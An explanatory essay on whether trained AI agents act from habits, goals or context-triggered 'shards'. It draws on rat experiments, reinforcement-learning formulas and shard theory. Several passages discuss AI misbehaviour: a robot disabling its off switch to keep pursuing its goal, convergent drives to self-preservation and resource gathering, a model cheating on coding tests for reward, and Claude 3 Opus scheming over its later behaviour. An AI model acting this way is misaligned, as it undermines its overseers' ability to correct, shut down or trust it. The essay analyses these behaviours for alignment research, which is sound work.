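# Context-triggered influences on decisions, between habits and goals, in trained agents

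## What do habit, goal and convergent drive mean for a trained agent?

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Engineers rarely write out its behaviour by hand. In reinforcement learning, one of the main methods, they let the program act, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the program's internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. This selects for behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. For example, a robot that reliably brings coffee may have learned a chain of fixed responses to corridors and coffee machines, or it may represent the delivered cup as an outcome and work out how to get there. Both kinds of robot can behave identically during training.

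The difference between habits and goals especially matters to people who worry about very capable AI systems. The standard argument that such systems would resist shutdown and gather resources is about agents that pursue goals, and it applies only weakly to agents that act from habit. Some researchers think training tends to produce something other than habits or goals. The best-known version of this idea is the "shard theory" of Alex Turner and Quintin Pope (2022). The older ideas it departs from come largely from experiments on rats.

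### The rat and the lever

A hungry rat in a box with a lever that releases food pellets soon learns to press the lever. Psychologists long disagreed about what the rat has learned. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) describes the two classic answers. Edward Thorndike held that the animal forms a link between a situation and a response, and that the food strengthens this link but is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that the animal learns something like a map of which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses it to choose.

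A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. A goal is an outcome that the agent represents and selects actions to bring about. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call behaviour goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge that the action brings about the outcome and the animal wants that outcome when it chooses.

Experimenters test whether a rat's lever pressing meets these conditions with outcome devaluation, since watching the rat press is not enough to tell. They first train the rat to press for pellets. Then they remove the lever and make the pellets unappealing, for instance by letting the rat eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Feeding the rat until it is full is a gentler alternative. Finally, they return the lever, disconnected from the food dispenser, and count the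 presses. If pressing still delivered pellets, the rat could learn during the test that it now leads to something unpleasant, and the count would no longer reflect only what it had learned before. Rats also press less over time when pressing brings no food, so *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) stresses the comparison with rats that go through the same final stage without having had their food devalued.

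A rat that presses a lever to get pellets should press less from the start of the test. It has learned that the lever brings pellets and, separately, that pellets now make it sick, and it can combine the two without having experienced them together. A rat that presses out of habit should keep pressing, because learning that pellets make it sick did not change the link between the lever and the pressing.

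When a food loses its value, rats may press much less for it or keep pressing, depending largely on how much training they have had. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an experiment by Adams. Devaluing the food sharply reduced pressing among rats that had already made 100 rewarded presses, but hardly affected rats that had made 500. A companion test leaves the food alone and changes the link between action and outcome, so that pellets arrive whether or not the rat presses. Goal-directed pressing then declines.

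The same animal can act out of habit at one step of a task and toward a goal at another, so it would be a mistake to classify the whole animal as habitual or goal-directed. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. Once full, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Only the chain pull, the step closest to the food, seemed goal-directed, while the earlier lever press seemed habitual.

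Habits can be "exquisitely context dependent", as Drummond and Niv put it. Someone walking home on autopilot still turns left at the correct corner, and after moving house may turn there by mistake. Sensitivity to context therefore does not by itself show that a behaviour is more than a habit. A behaviour is habitual when the current value of its outcome makes no difference to it.

### Stored values and predicted consequences

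Reinforcement learning has two families of methods that reproduce this contrast. Daw and colleagues matched model-free learning to habits and model-based control to goal-directed action.

A model-free learner stores a number, Q(s,a), for each action a that it can take in each situation s. The number estimates how much reward will follow in the long run. In Q-learning, the textbook version, the agent revises the number every time it acts:

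Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest number stored for any action available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far each correction goes. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. To choose, the agent looks up the stored numbers and takes the action with the highest one.

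A model-based controller uses a learned world model to predict what follows from its actions. Daw and colleagues divide the model into three parts: where each action leads, what outcome occurs there, and what that outcome is currently worth. The controller plans by simulating possible courses of action with the model and comparing their total worth.

A maze of three rooms shows the difference. From the start room, the left door leads to a room with cheese, worth 10 to the agent, and the right door leads to a room with raisins, worth 6. Passing through a door earns nothing, and eating ends the run. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5.

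After long training, the model-free agent has stored a value of 10 for eating the cheese and 6 for eating the raisins. It has also stored 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the left door and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for the right door, so it goes left. The model-based agent calculates the same door values when it chooses and also goes left, so an observer could not tell the two agents apart.

Now suppose the cheese becomes worthless, and both agents learn this outside the maze, as the rat did with its pellets. The model-based agent changes one entry in its model, the value of cheese, from 10 to 0. It then calculates a value of 0 for the left door and 5.4 for the right, so it goes right on the next run. The model-free agent changes nothing yet, because it updates its stored values only when it acts in the maze. The table shows those values at the start of each run.

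| Run after devaluation | Left door | Eating cheese | Right door | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 5.4 | left | right |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 5.4 | left | right |
| 3 | 6.75 | 2.5 | 5.4 | left | right |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 5.4 | right | right |

The model-free agent makes three wasted trips. The first does not lower the left door's value, because the agent updates that value on entering the cheese room, before it has tasted anything. The reduction then spreads back one step per run, so correcting the values in a longer maze would take more runs. Drummond and Niv explain that the agent has no shortcut because it stores only the sum of everything it expects later. The left door's value of 9 contains no separate entry for cheese that the agent could remove.

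Model-based control is flexible but takes a lot of computation. An agent that chooses between two doors in each of twenty successive rooms has more than a million routes to compare. Practical planners search some routes and use stored values for the rest, much as chess players look a few moves ahead and then judge the position by experience. For this reason, Daw and colleagues place the two methods at the ends of a spectrum. They also suggest that the brain runs both and uses whichever estimate is more certain at the moment. Stored values become reliable only after much experience, which would explain the behavior of the rats with 500 rewarded presses.

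The match between habits and model-free learning is imperfect. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) objects that rewarding outcomes drive model-free learning throughout, whereas a habit is supposed to be independent of its outcome. In the modelling work of *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), habits grew stronger through repetition alone, which the Q-learning formula has no term for. In support of the match, *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) linked people's reliance on model-based learning to resistance to habits. An editorial, *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021), points out that in both accounts past rewards govern the response and current goals do not. That is enough agreement for the way AI researchers use the comparison, but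 it would be rash to apply the finer details of rat habits to machines.

### What the training label leaves open

Few modern agents keep a table of values, and many use a policy network instead. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy network is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, that computes those probabilities from what the agent observes. When a language model acts as an agent, it observes the text so far, and each action is the next fragment of text.

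The usual notation is π(a|s,θ), the probability of action a in situation s given the weights θ. One of the simplest training rules lets the agent act for a while, adds up the reward G that followed an action, and then changes the weights:

θ ← θ + αG ∇ln π(a|s,θ)

The symbol ∇ln π stands for the direction to move the weights to make the action more probable. A large positive G moves them far in that direction, and a negative G moves them the opposite way. The rule contains no world model, so textbooks class it as model-free.

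Model-free training does not necessarily produce a bundle of habits. "Model-free" describes how the weights change, and the training rule does not limit what the network computes between observation and action. If predicting consequences earns more reward than reacting, and the network is large enough to do it, the rule will strengthen the weights that do the predicting. The network can then plan internally although nobody built a planner into it, and researchers have found planning inside some networks trained this way. A Q-table in a three-room maze cannot learn to plan, because it consists of four numbers and a lookup.

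Outcome devaluation also becomes harder to interpret. Engineers usually freeze a network's weights before putting it to use, so information that the cheese has spoiled has to reach it as an observation. Suppose that on each training run, a notice at the maze entrance showed which food had gone bad, and the trained network turns right whenever the notice lists cheese. It passes the devaluation test on the first run, but two different mechanisms could explain this. The network might represent the cheese as being behind the left door and avoid that door because the cheese is spoiled. Or it might have learned to associate this notice with the right door, which is a habit with a more elaborate trigger. To distinguish them, an experimenter could swap the two foods, let the network observe the swap, and check whether it now goes left when the notice lists cheese. A network that has only associated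 the notice with the right door would still go right, to the spoiled cheese.

### The argument for convergent drives

A convergent drive is a tendency, such as preserving oneself or gaining resources, that serves most goals, so many researchers expect it in agents with very different goals. Omohundro (2007), *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have such tendencies unless their designers counteract them. In a 2008 talk, transcribed in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he argued that a robot built only to play chess would resist being unplugged because it could not play while switched off. Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later condensed the argument.

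The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and stated it more carefully. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he derived the drives from what is useful to an agent with almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The argument runs as follows.

1. The agent has a final goal, and the goal concerns outcomes some way into the future.
2. The agent can predict how its actions affect the chances of reaching the goal, and it chooses actions that improve them.
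3. For a wide range of goals and situations, the chances are better if the agent continues to exist, keeps its present goal and controls more resources.
4. The agent is intelligent enough to recognise this, and no cost or competing motive outweighs the benefit.
5. Therefore the agent will tend to protect itself, guard its goal against change and acquire resources, even if nobody gave it any of these aims.

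Suppose the robot's goal is to play as many games as possible. It will play 100 more if it stays on, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before the first. If it does nothing, it can expect to play 90 games. If it uses the time of one game to disable the switch, it can expect to play 99. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death.

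Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that tugs at the agent. He observed that people file tax returns because doing so serves nearly all their other aims, yet nobody speaks of a drive to file taxes. He also qualified the third premise. A program that can copy itself may give little weight to the survival of any one copy and much more to the survival of its goal. An agent would sometimes change its own goal on purpose, for example to make a promise credible to others. Gathering resources is worthwhile only when it takes little enough effort, though even a modest goal can give an agent a use for more of them. An agent whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to recheck the count.

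None of these refinements addresses the first premise. Omohundro built it into his definition of an intelligent system, as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, and added that he did not care whether the system was a neural network or a theorem prover. But it is uncertain whether training produces a system that fits this definition, and the argument also requires the goal to be a lasting one. If the robot's goal is only to win the current game, and it will not be switched off until the game ends, it gains nothing by disabling the switch. By the devaluation test, a rat is goal-directed if it presses a lever because it wants a pellet now, whether or not it cares about tomorrow's pellets. The test therefore cannot establish what the argument requires in its full strength, which is something close to a global goal that guides the agent's choices in every context, including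 contexts in which a switch or a bank account comes up for the first time.

Omohundro did offer a reason to expect agents to end up with such goals. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, even by their own standards. He argued that a system able to modify itself would remove such inconsistencies and behave as if it maximised a single measure of value. Bostrom was more cautious about inconsistent beliefs about probabilities. An agent with such beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it expects to meet no bookmakers, it loses little by staying inconsistent. Omohundro's argument also assumes that a system that repairs its own preferences already cares, across many situations, about not wasting what it has.

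The Q-table agent in the maze and the chess robot that protects its off switch are extreme cases. The Q-table agent reacts to the room it is in and predicts nothing, while the robot uses everything it can predict to pursue one lasting goal. Could training produce an influence that is inactive in most situations, like a habit, but uses prediction and planning, like a goal, once its trigger appears?

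## What is supposed to lie between a habit and a goal?

Turner and Pope think that people are full of such influences, and that training will give AI agents something similar. They set out the idea in an essay of September 2022. A short summary under the same title, CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes values as contextual influences on decision-making that form through reinforcement, the strengthening of whatever thoughts led up to a reward. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked.)

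On this view, a person who values friendship has something in their brain that makes them more likely, in a range of situations, to choose actions and plans that involve their friends. It may prompt them to tell a joke at a party but do nothing while they fill in a tax form. A person can value friendship in this way without ranking every possible future by how much friendship it contains.

### Shards and their triggers

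In Turner and Pope's vocabulary, a shard is a set of contextual influences that grew from similar reinforcement events, and a subshard is one of its parts. Turner gives the example of a person who values candy. One subshard might make the person grab any candy that appears in the centre of their view. Another might make them salivate when they are a little hungry and hear the word "candy". A more elaborate one becomes active when the person is very hungry, their blood sugar is low and a half-formed plan suggests that they could get some candy. It then makes getting candy a subgoal for the person's general planning ability. A real candy shard would have thousands of such parts, and the person would still value candy if a few of them disappeared.

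Unlike grabbing and salivating, setting a subgoal does not look like a reflex. A person with the subgoal of getting candy might remember a shop, work out that it closes at six and catch a bus. They may never have taken that bus to get candy before, and they use the same planning ability for whatever else they care about. None of this happens after a large meal.

The trigger consists of whatever inputs reach the circuit, and these can be internal, such as a memory, hunger or an unfinished plan. Two people at the same shop window can therefore be in different contexts, and so can one person before and after lunch. David Udell, who took part in the same research programme, adds in *Shard Theory* (2022) that a shard can respond only to things that the network represents somewhere. For example, a candy shard cannot activate if nothing in the network distinguishes candy from other objects.

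Influences differ in how many situations trigger them and in how much prediction they use. These vary separately, so there is no single scale with habits at one end and goals at the other. Salivating at a word has a narrow trigger and involves no planning. The small movements that keep a person upright involve no planning either, but they go on for most of the day. A chess player may plan ten moves ahead at the board and never think about chess elsewhere. A parent's concern for a child can affect nearly every decision and draw on everything the parent knows.

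Turner and Pope guessed in 2022 that most shards pursue an end only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does, and they rejected the picture of shards as little people in the head, each with its own beliefs and plans. Turner suspects that even the most advanced shards rely on a world model that the whole agent shares. Udell allows for more independence. If shards share recognition circuits, they also share one world model, but a shard with its own recognition circuits would have a private world model, which would guide behaviour only while that shard was active. He also thinks that researchers can usefully model large shards as players in a negotiation. The *Shard Theory* topic page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this discussion, suggests that such negotiations might explain why people act against their better judgement.

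A shard with its own beliefs, goals and plans would be a smaller goal-directed agent. A theory that explained an agent's behaviour by such parts would still have to explain how the parts came to have goals, and critics of shard theory have complained that it leaves this unexplained.

### Bids and grades

An agent with a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest expected number. In Turner and Pope's account of values, an active shard instead pushes for or against the options the agent is currently considering. They compare this to bidding. A candy shard bids for plans that the world model predicts will lead to candy, and perhaps against plans that it predicts will not. It makes no bids while inactive.

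Turner concludes that it makes no sense to speak of maximising a value of this kind, because a value is a piece of decision-making machinery and not a quantity. An engineer could search for the input that makes the candy circuit fire hardest, but would probably find some odd pattern rather than a life with plenty of candy.

The distinction matters in practice when an agent scores many options. Scores contain errors, and the highest-scoring option tends to be one with a large error in its favour. Suppose a million plans are equally good, and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winning plan will look almost five points better than it is. With only three plans, the average overestimate is less than one point. Turner argues that people avoid the worst of this problem because they choose among a few plans that their values helped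 bring to mind. An agent that can think about its own thinking will also avoid plans it expects to mislead it.

An agent loses the protection of considering only a few plans if a shard uses a powerful planner. A planner that searches a million plans for the one with the most predicted candy will run into the same errors, whatever triggered the search. Avoiding them then depends on how well the agent foresees its own mistakes.

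Pope's account leaves more room for grading than Turner's. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope divided values into two parts. The first is a bias in which plans come to mind. When people think about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they imagine firefighters rescuing her. Hardly anyone thinks of an explosion that throws her corpse clear, though that would also get her out. The second is a preference among plans or outcomes once the person compares them. Ranking outcomes is close to what a utility function does.

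Udell goes further and describes shards as the form a utility function takes in an agent with limited computing power. A utility function over all possible worlds would never fit into a brain, so the brain keeps only a few of its terms, one per shard. If he is right, bids and grades differ mainly in scope. For example, a person can prefer candy to an apple at the checkout without having a settled preference between a world with more candy and one with more apples.

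The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that plans also come to mind because they are familiar or easy, which seems to have little to do with values. Pope answered that the difference is partly in what people endorse in themselves and each other. Someone who knows the programming language Python best might not mind a pill that made them better at JavaScript instead, but they would want to remain a good person. The everyday meaning of "values" is therefore much narrower than Turner and Pope's definition, which includes salivating at a word.

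### A formula and three tests

Turner and Pope give no formula for how bids combine. The following one is an illustration only and not part of their theory:

P(a|c) ∝ exp Σᵢ gᵢ(c)·bᵢ(a,c)

P(a|c) is the probability that the agent chooses option a in context c. Each influence i has a level of activity gᵢ(c), between 0 and 1, and a bid bᵢ(a,c) on each option, which is positive if the influence pushes the agent toward the option and negative if it pushes the agent away. An option's score is the sum of the bids on it, each multiplied by the activity of its influence. P(a|c) is the exponential of option a's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' scores.

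Suppose that an office worker can take a piece of candy, make tea or go on writing a report. The sight of a candy bowl fully activates a candy influence (g = 1), which adds 2 to the score for taking candy and 0 to the other scores. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the probability of taking candy is 7.39/9.39, or 79 per cent. When the bowl is out of sight, g is 0 and each option has a probability of one third. If the bowl is back in view and a deadline activates another influence, which adds 3 to the score for writing, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 20.09. Although the candy influence is as strong as before, the probability of taking candy falls to 26 per cent, and the probability of writing is 71 per cent.

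In a reflex, the bid b does not depend on predicted consequences. A reflex to reach for the bowl adds 2 to reaching whether or not reaching will bring any candy. In a global goal, b depends on predicted consequences, and the activity g is the same in every context. Turner and Pope are interested in the case where g varies by context and b can depend on planning.

Outcome devaluation can distinguish the reflex from the other two cases, but it cannot distinguish a contextual influence from a global goal. Distinguishing those two requires a test that removes the trigger while keeping the outcome within reach. The table shows how the worker would behave if controlled by only one of the three.

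| Test | Reflex | Contextual influence with planning | Global goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devalue the outcome: the worker learns that the candy has spoiled | Reaches for it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Block the usual route: a glass screen stands in front of the bowl | Reaches into the glass | Reaches around the screen | Reaches around the screen |
| Remove the trigger: the bowl is in a drawer, and the worker knows this | Ignores the drawer | Ignores the drawer | Opens the drawer |

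Real experiments would be harder to interpret. Feeding an animal until it is full, the gentler way to devalue its food, also removes its hunger, which may be part of the trigger. If the animal then presses the lever less, it may have worked out that the food is now worth less to it, or the influence may just not have been triggered. Making the food itself unappealing avoids some of this ambiguity.

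The drawer test has a similar weakness, because a memory of candy can act as a trigger, as the sight of it can. A worker who opens the drawer may have a global goal or may just have thought of candy. A person also has many influences at once. News that the candy has spoiled might activate a fear of illness that outweighs the reflex to reach. The worker would then leave the candy alone and pass the devaluation test, even though the reflex is intact.

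Researchers can try to switch off one component of a neural network and leave the rest running. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen suggests measuring a component's influence in a given context by how much removing it changes the probabilities of the agent's actions. The proposed measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match. In the office example without the deadline, removing the candy influence changes the probabilities from 79, 11 and 11 per cent to one third each, a divergence of 0.47. When the bowl is out of sight, removing the influence changes nothing, so the divergence is 0. A contextual influence should therefore score high in some contexts and close to zero in most. Mallen offers the method only as an illustration, because what an experimenter deletes from a network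 may not correspond to anything meaningful in it.

### Rarely relevant or rarely active

An influence can score zero in a context where the agent still cares about the outcome. Mallen calls a motivation sparse if the agent always has it but can seldom act on it, and context-dependent if the agent has it only in some contexts. Mallen uses "motivation" to mean a computation that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some result X. That result can be remote, such as a fortune in ten years, or immediate, such as a closing bracket in a line of code.

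Both of Mallen's main examples concern AI systems that write software. Developers often reward such a system for code that passes automatic tests, but some tests contain mistakes, so only wrong code will pass them. A system might always care about passing faulty tests but show this only when it meets one, which makes the motivation sparse. Mallen's example of a context-dependent motivation is a model studied at the AI company Anthropic, which tried to cheat its way to reward in coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary chat. Mallen uses "kludge" for a mixture of narrow motivations, of either sort, that together earn high reward in training.

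In the formula, a sparse motivation has a g of 1 everywhere, but in most contexts its bid is the same for every option. Equal bids cancel out because they multiply every exponential by the same factor. A context-dependent motivation has a g of 0 outside its own contexts. When no option affects X, the two produce identical behaviour.

An experimenter could tell them apart by offering a choice that affects X in a context where the motivation normally plays no part. Suppose a user is chatting with the system about holidays and asks it to pick one of two programming jobs for the next day. The jobs differ only in that one has faulty tests that the system could easily pass. A system that is always motivated to pass such tests has a reason to pick that job, while one that is motivated only when coding does not. Mentioning programming might itself activate a coding motivation, so the experimenter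 would need to repeat the test with different wordings, including some that describe the jobs without technical terms.

Observations of real systems often fit both descriptions. Mallen cites Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model that sometimes schemed, here meaning that it sought influence over its own later behaviour to serve a further aim. In some conversations about animal welfare, that aim was animal welfare, and in some other conversations it was to stay harmless in the long run. The model may have held each value only in its own context, or it may have held both all along and met situations in which only one was relevant. The difference matters because an agent has a reason to prepare for later chances to act on a motivation only while it holds that motivation.

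### Could any behaviour fit?

A sceptic may say that contextual influences and global goals are two descriptions of the same thing. The worker who ignores the candy in the drawer could have a global goal of eating candy whenever a bowl is in view. The formula supports this. If B(a,c) is the sum of all the weighted bids on option a in context c, then a single influence that bids B(a,c), with a g of 1 in every context, will produce exactly the same behaviour.

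Mallen concedes that a collection of context-dependent motivations can represent any AI, since each context can be assigned a motivation to do whatever the AI in fact does there. Mallen considers this flexibility an advantage, because a single framework can then cover both goal-directed behaviour and mere routine. Similarly, any agent maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the exact course of action it follows and 0 to all others. Because both descriptions can be made to fit any past behaviour, a good fit is not evidence for one over the other, and they have to be tested on predictions that could turn out wrong.

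Turner made one such prediction in a discussion of Anthis's *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* (2022). Suppose an agent trains on mazes where it starts on the left and the red exit is somewhere in the right half. Turner expected the trained agent to competently go right when it could see nothing red and go to red squares when it could see them. The prediction would fail if the agent searched for the end of the maze in every context, or if it wandered aimlessly when no red square was in view. Turner and his colleagues later examined a real maze network with a similar prediction in mind. Even if the prediction succeeded, a sceptic could still describe the agent as having a single conditional goal.

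An agent that avoids its own triggers is a harder case for the sceptic. For example, the office worker might arrive in the morning with the deadline in mind and the candy bowl out of sight. A short corridor leads past the bowl, and a longer one does not. The worker's world model predicts that seeing the bowl will activate the candy influence and lead to an hour of lost writing, so the deadline influence pushes the worker toward the long corridor. Because the candy influence is inactive, nothing pushes the other way, and the worker walks further to avoid candy they would have eaten if they had seen it.

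A goal to eat candy whenever a bowl is in view does not predict that the worker will take the long corridor to avoid seeing the bowl. If eating is worth the lost hour once the worker sees the bowl, then under the same goal it was already worth it in the corridor. The sceptic can repair the description by adding that the worker dislikes temptation, and so ranks never seeing the bowl above seeing it and eating. Both accounts then fit what the worker did this morning, but they predict different behaviour once the report is finished. If the deadline triggered the influence behind the detour, that influence will no longer be active, and the worker will stop taking the long corridor. A worker with a lasting dislike of temptation would keep taking it.

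Udell gives real-life examples of this kind. Some people alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. Someone who dislikes their own egotism may turn down the best law school that admits them, for fear of becoming more egotistical there. Most people refuse heroin although they know it is intensely rewarding. Udell thinks a fixed utility function makes such behaviour mysterious, but this overstates the case for two of the examples. Heroin threatens almost everything else a person cares about, so refusing it needs no special explanation, and the law student may prefer to be less egotistical. The drinker is better evidence, because the same person avoids bars at one time and drinks heavily at another.

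This prediction applies only to agents that can foresee their own reactions. A small network that cannot might have many contextual influences and still not avoid the situations that trigger them.

### Old ideas and missing mathematics

Even sympathetic readers have doubted that shard theory is a theory. Anthis described it as mostly a language in which someone might later state one, much as causal diagrams gave statisticians a language for causal claims. He thought that the original essay would lose very little if "value" replaced "shard" throughout. Turner accepted part of the criticism, saying that the name may have been a mistake and that the work did not yet make precise predictions, though he maintained that it made informal ones. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Leon Lang (2023) recommended treating it as a set of related claims and judging each separately. That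 seems right, because a reader could accept that trained agents have contextual influences and still doubt that those influences share a planner.

The lack of mathematics is clearest in the claim that shards compete. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) found it unsurprising that networks would cache behaviours, since the usual training methods store ready-made responses that save the network from working everything out afresh. It found it harder to explain why behaviour should split into distinct shards, or what it could mean for shards to compete or form coalitions inside a neural network. In the formula above, two influences compete when they raise the exponents of different options. But a sum can be divided into parts in endless ways, so the formula does not show that a network contains the particular parts someone has written down. That claim would gain support if switching off one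 component removed a single influence and left the others intact. Turner and Pope gave no procedure for listing the shards in a trained network.

Other critics objected that the true parts of shard theory were old. Machine-learning researchers sceptical of neural networks had long described them as collections of rules of thumb, and Marvin Minsky had described a mind made of simple parts in *The Society of Mind* in the 1980s. Neuroscientists already had a model of the lamprey, a primitive fish, in which brain regions bid for control of the muscles and the strongest bid wins. *Shard theory is it true for humans* (2024) noted that the emphasis on context resembles conditioning, a form of learning that psychologists have studied for a century. It also pointed out that shard theory does not address top-down influences in the brain, which may make the learning of values less local than the theory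 suggests.

Turner replied that the comparison with rules of thumb suggests a collection of shallow statistical tricks, whereas he was interested in how simple rules combine to produce intelligence. That is a real difference in emphasis, but how the rules combine is the part of the theory that he and Pope developed least. Their early examples are rules such as grabbing the juice in front of you. Their later ones are sophisticated enough to bargain with each other, and Turner and Pope say little about the stages in between.

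The "option", which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined in 1999, is a close relative of the shard within reinforcement learning. An option consists of a set of situations in which the agent may start it, a policy that selects actions while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each situation. "Walk to the kitchen" could be an option that may start anywhere in the office and stops at the kitchen door. A higher-level policy chooses among options as though each were a single action, and learns from reward which to choose.

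An option's starting situations differ from a trigger because they only make the option available, while a trigger makes an influence active whether or not anything chooses it. In the basic scheme, one option at a time controls the agent, but several shards can bid on the same decision, as candy and the deadline did. A higher-level policy selects options, whereas shard theory has no chooser apart from whatever process combines the bids. Engineers usually write options by hand or run an algorithm designed to discover them. Turner and Pope claim that shards appear during ordinary training, without anyone setting out to create them.

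## How would training produce such influences?

Turner and Pope use the example of a baby who comes to like juice to explain how training could produce such influences. They make three assumptions about the brain. First, the fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out close to random. Second, the brain learns to predict its next sensory input. Third, it also learns by reinforcement, with inborn circuits that release reward when, for example, sugar touches the tongue. On these assumptions, the baby's genes provide the reward but not the concept of juice or a plan for getting any.

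### From a reflex to a plan

At first the baby waves her arms about and happens to bring a juice pouch to her mouth. The sugar triggers reward, which makes her more likely to move the same way when she next sees a pouch. After enough of these accidents, she reflexively grabs a pouch and drinks when it is in front of her.

Meanwhile she has been building a crude world model, which keeps track of objects she cannot see. One day the pouch is behind her, and her world model places it there. She happens to turn around. The sight of the pouch sets off the reflex, she drinks, and the reward strengthens turning around as well as grabbing. From then on she is more likely to turn when she believes there is juice behind her, even though she cannot see it.

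Longer sequences can form in the same way. If she crawls into the kitchen and finds juice, the reward strengthens crawling toward places where her world model puts juice. Different routes work on different days, so a simple planning routine that checks which movement would bring her closer to the juice succeeds more often than a memory of any one route. Eventually she develops planning abilities that she also uses to reach toys and parents, and the juice influence draws on them. When it is active, it makes her more likely to choose multi-step plans that her world model predicts will end in juice, such as pushing a chair to the shelf and climbing up.

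The early steps are plausible because each adds one action to a sequence that already ends in reward, and one action can easily happen by chance. The last step is harder to accept because, although reward will reinforce a planning routine once a crude one exists, that does not explain how the crude one arises.

The story does explain why the influence would depend on context. Every reward that strengthened it came when the baby saw juice, thought of juice or believed that some was nearby, so nothing strengthened a push toward juice at other times.

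### One update in numbers

A network with a single weight shows the same effect exactly. The training rule is the one given earlier, except that engineers usually replace the reward G with the advantage A, which measures how much better things went than the agent does on average in that situation:

θ ← θ + αA ∇ln π(a|s,θ)

Suppose the network either grabs or does nothing, and the probability of grabbing is P(grab) = σ(w·g). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The input g, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the network detects a juice pouch, and the weight w is how strongly g pushes the network to grab. At the start w is 0, so the network grabs half the time, whatever the value of g.

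The network now grabs while a pouch is in full view (g = 1), and the advantage is +1. For this network, the slope of ln P(grab) with respect to w is (1 − P)·g, which is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, w rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| How strongly the network registers a pouch (g) | P(grab) before | P(grab) after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One rewarded grab has produced a small contextual influence toward grabbing. The influence is present when a pouch is in view, very weak when the network detects something faintly like a pouch, and absent otherwise. The context also limits learning. If the same rewarded grab had happened at g = 0.2, w would have risen by only 0.05, and at g = 0 it would not have changed.

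In a real network, g depends on many adjustable weights, so training can widen or narrow the trigger. Different influences also share weights, so an update in one context can change behaviour in others. Experiments are needed to find out how large these effects are.

The reward set the size and direction of one change to w, but it is not one of the network's inputs. After the change, the network contains a weight of 0.25 and no record of what caused it. Reward can therefore produce all of an agent's behaviour without the agent representing reward at all.

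### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes an agent during training but need not become what the agent wants. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and he expected that training would rarely produce one.

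Turner's example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a reward button each time it does. Later the robot finds out what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it would want to press the button itself, because training has strengthened its responses to rubbish but not yet any thoughts about the button. If the robot can foresee how training will change it, it will also predict that pressing the button would teach it to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor.

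The second part of this argument requires a robot that cares about future rubbish even when it sees none. The argument for convergent drives depends on a lasting goal of this kind, and Turner acknowledges relying on instrumental convergence here. A robot whose concern for rubbish is active only when rubbish is in view would have no such reason to protect that concern. It might press the button by accident, and the reward would then make it more likely to press it again. For that case, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand the consequences.

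Turner first described reward as strengthening the computations that ran before it, but he corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true in general. In the worked example, for instance, w was 0 before the update, so registering the pouch contributed nothing to the decision to grab. The rule still created a push from the pouch to grabbing, because it strengthens connections that would have made the action more likely, whether or not they helped to cause it. Turner now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and shapes the agent's thinking in the process. He later added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods, which include this rule.

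Training that selects agents for earning high reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object there, then training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting the exit and wanting red things. Turner uses evolution to answer the objection that training should end with agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, and few people make that their main aim.

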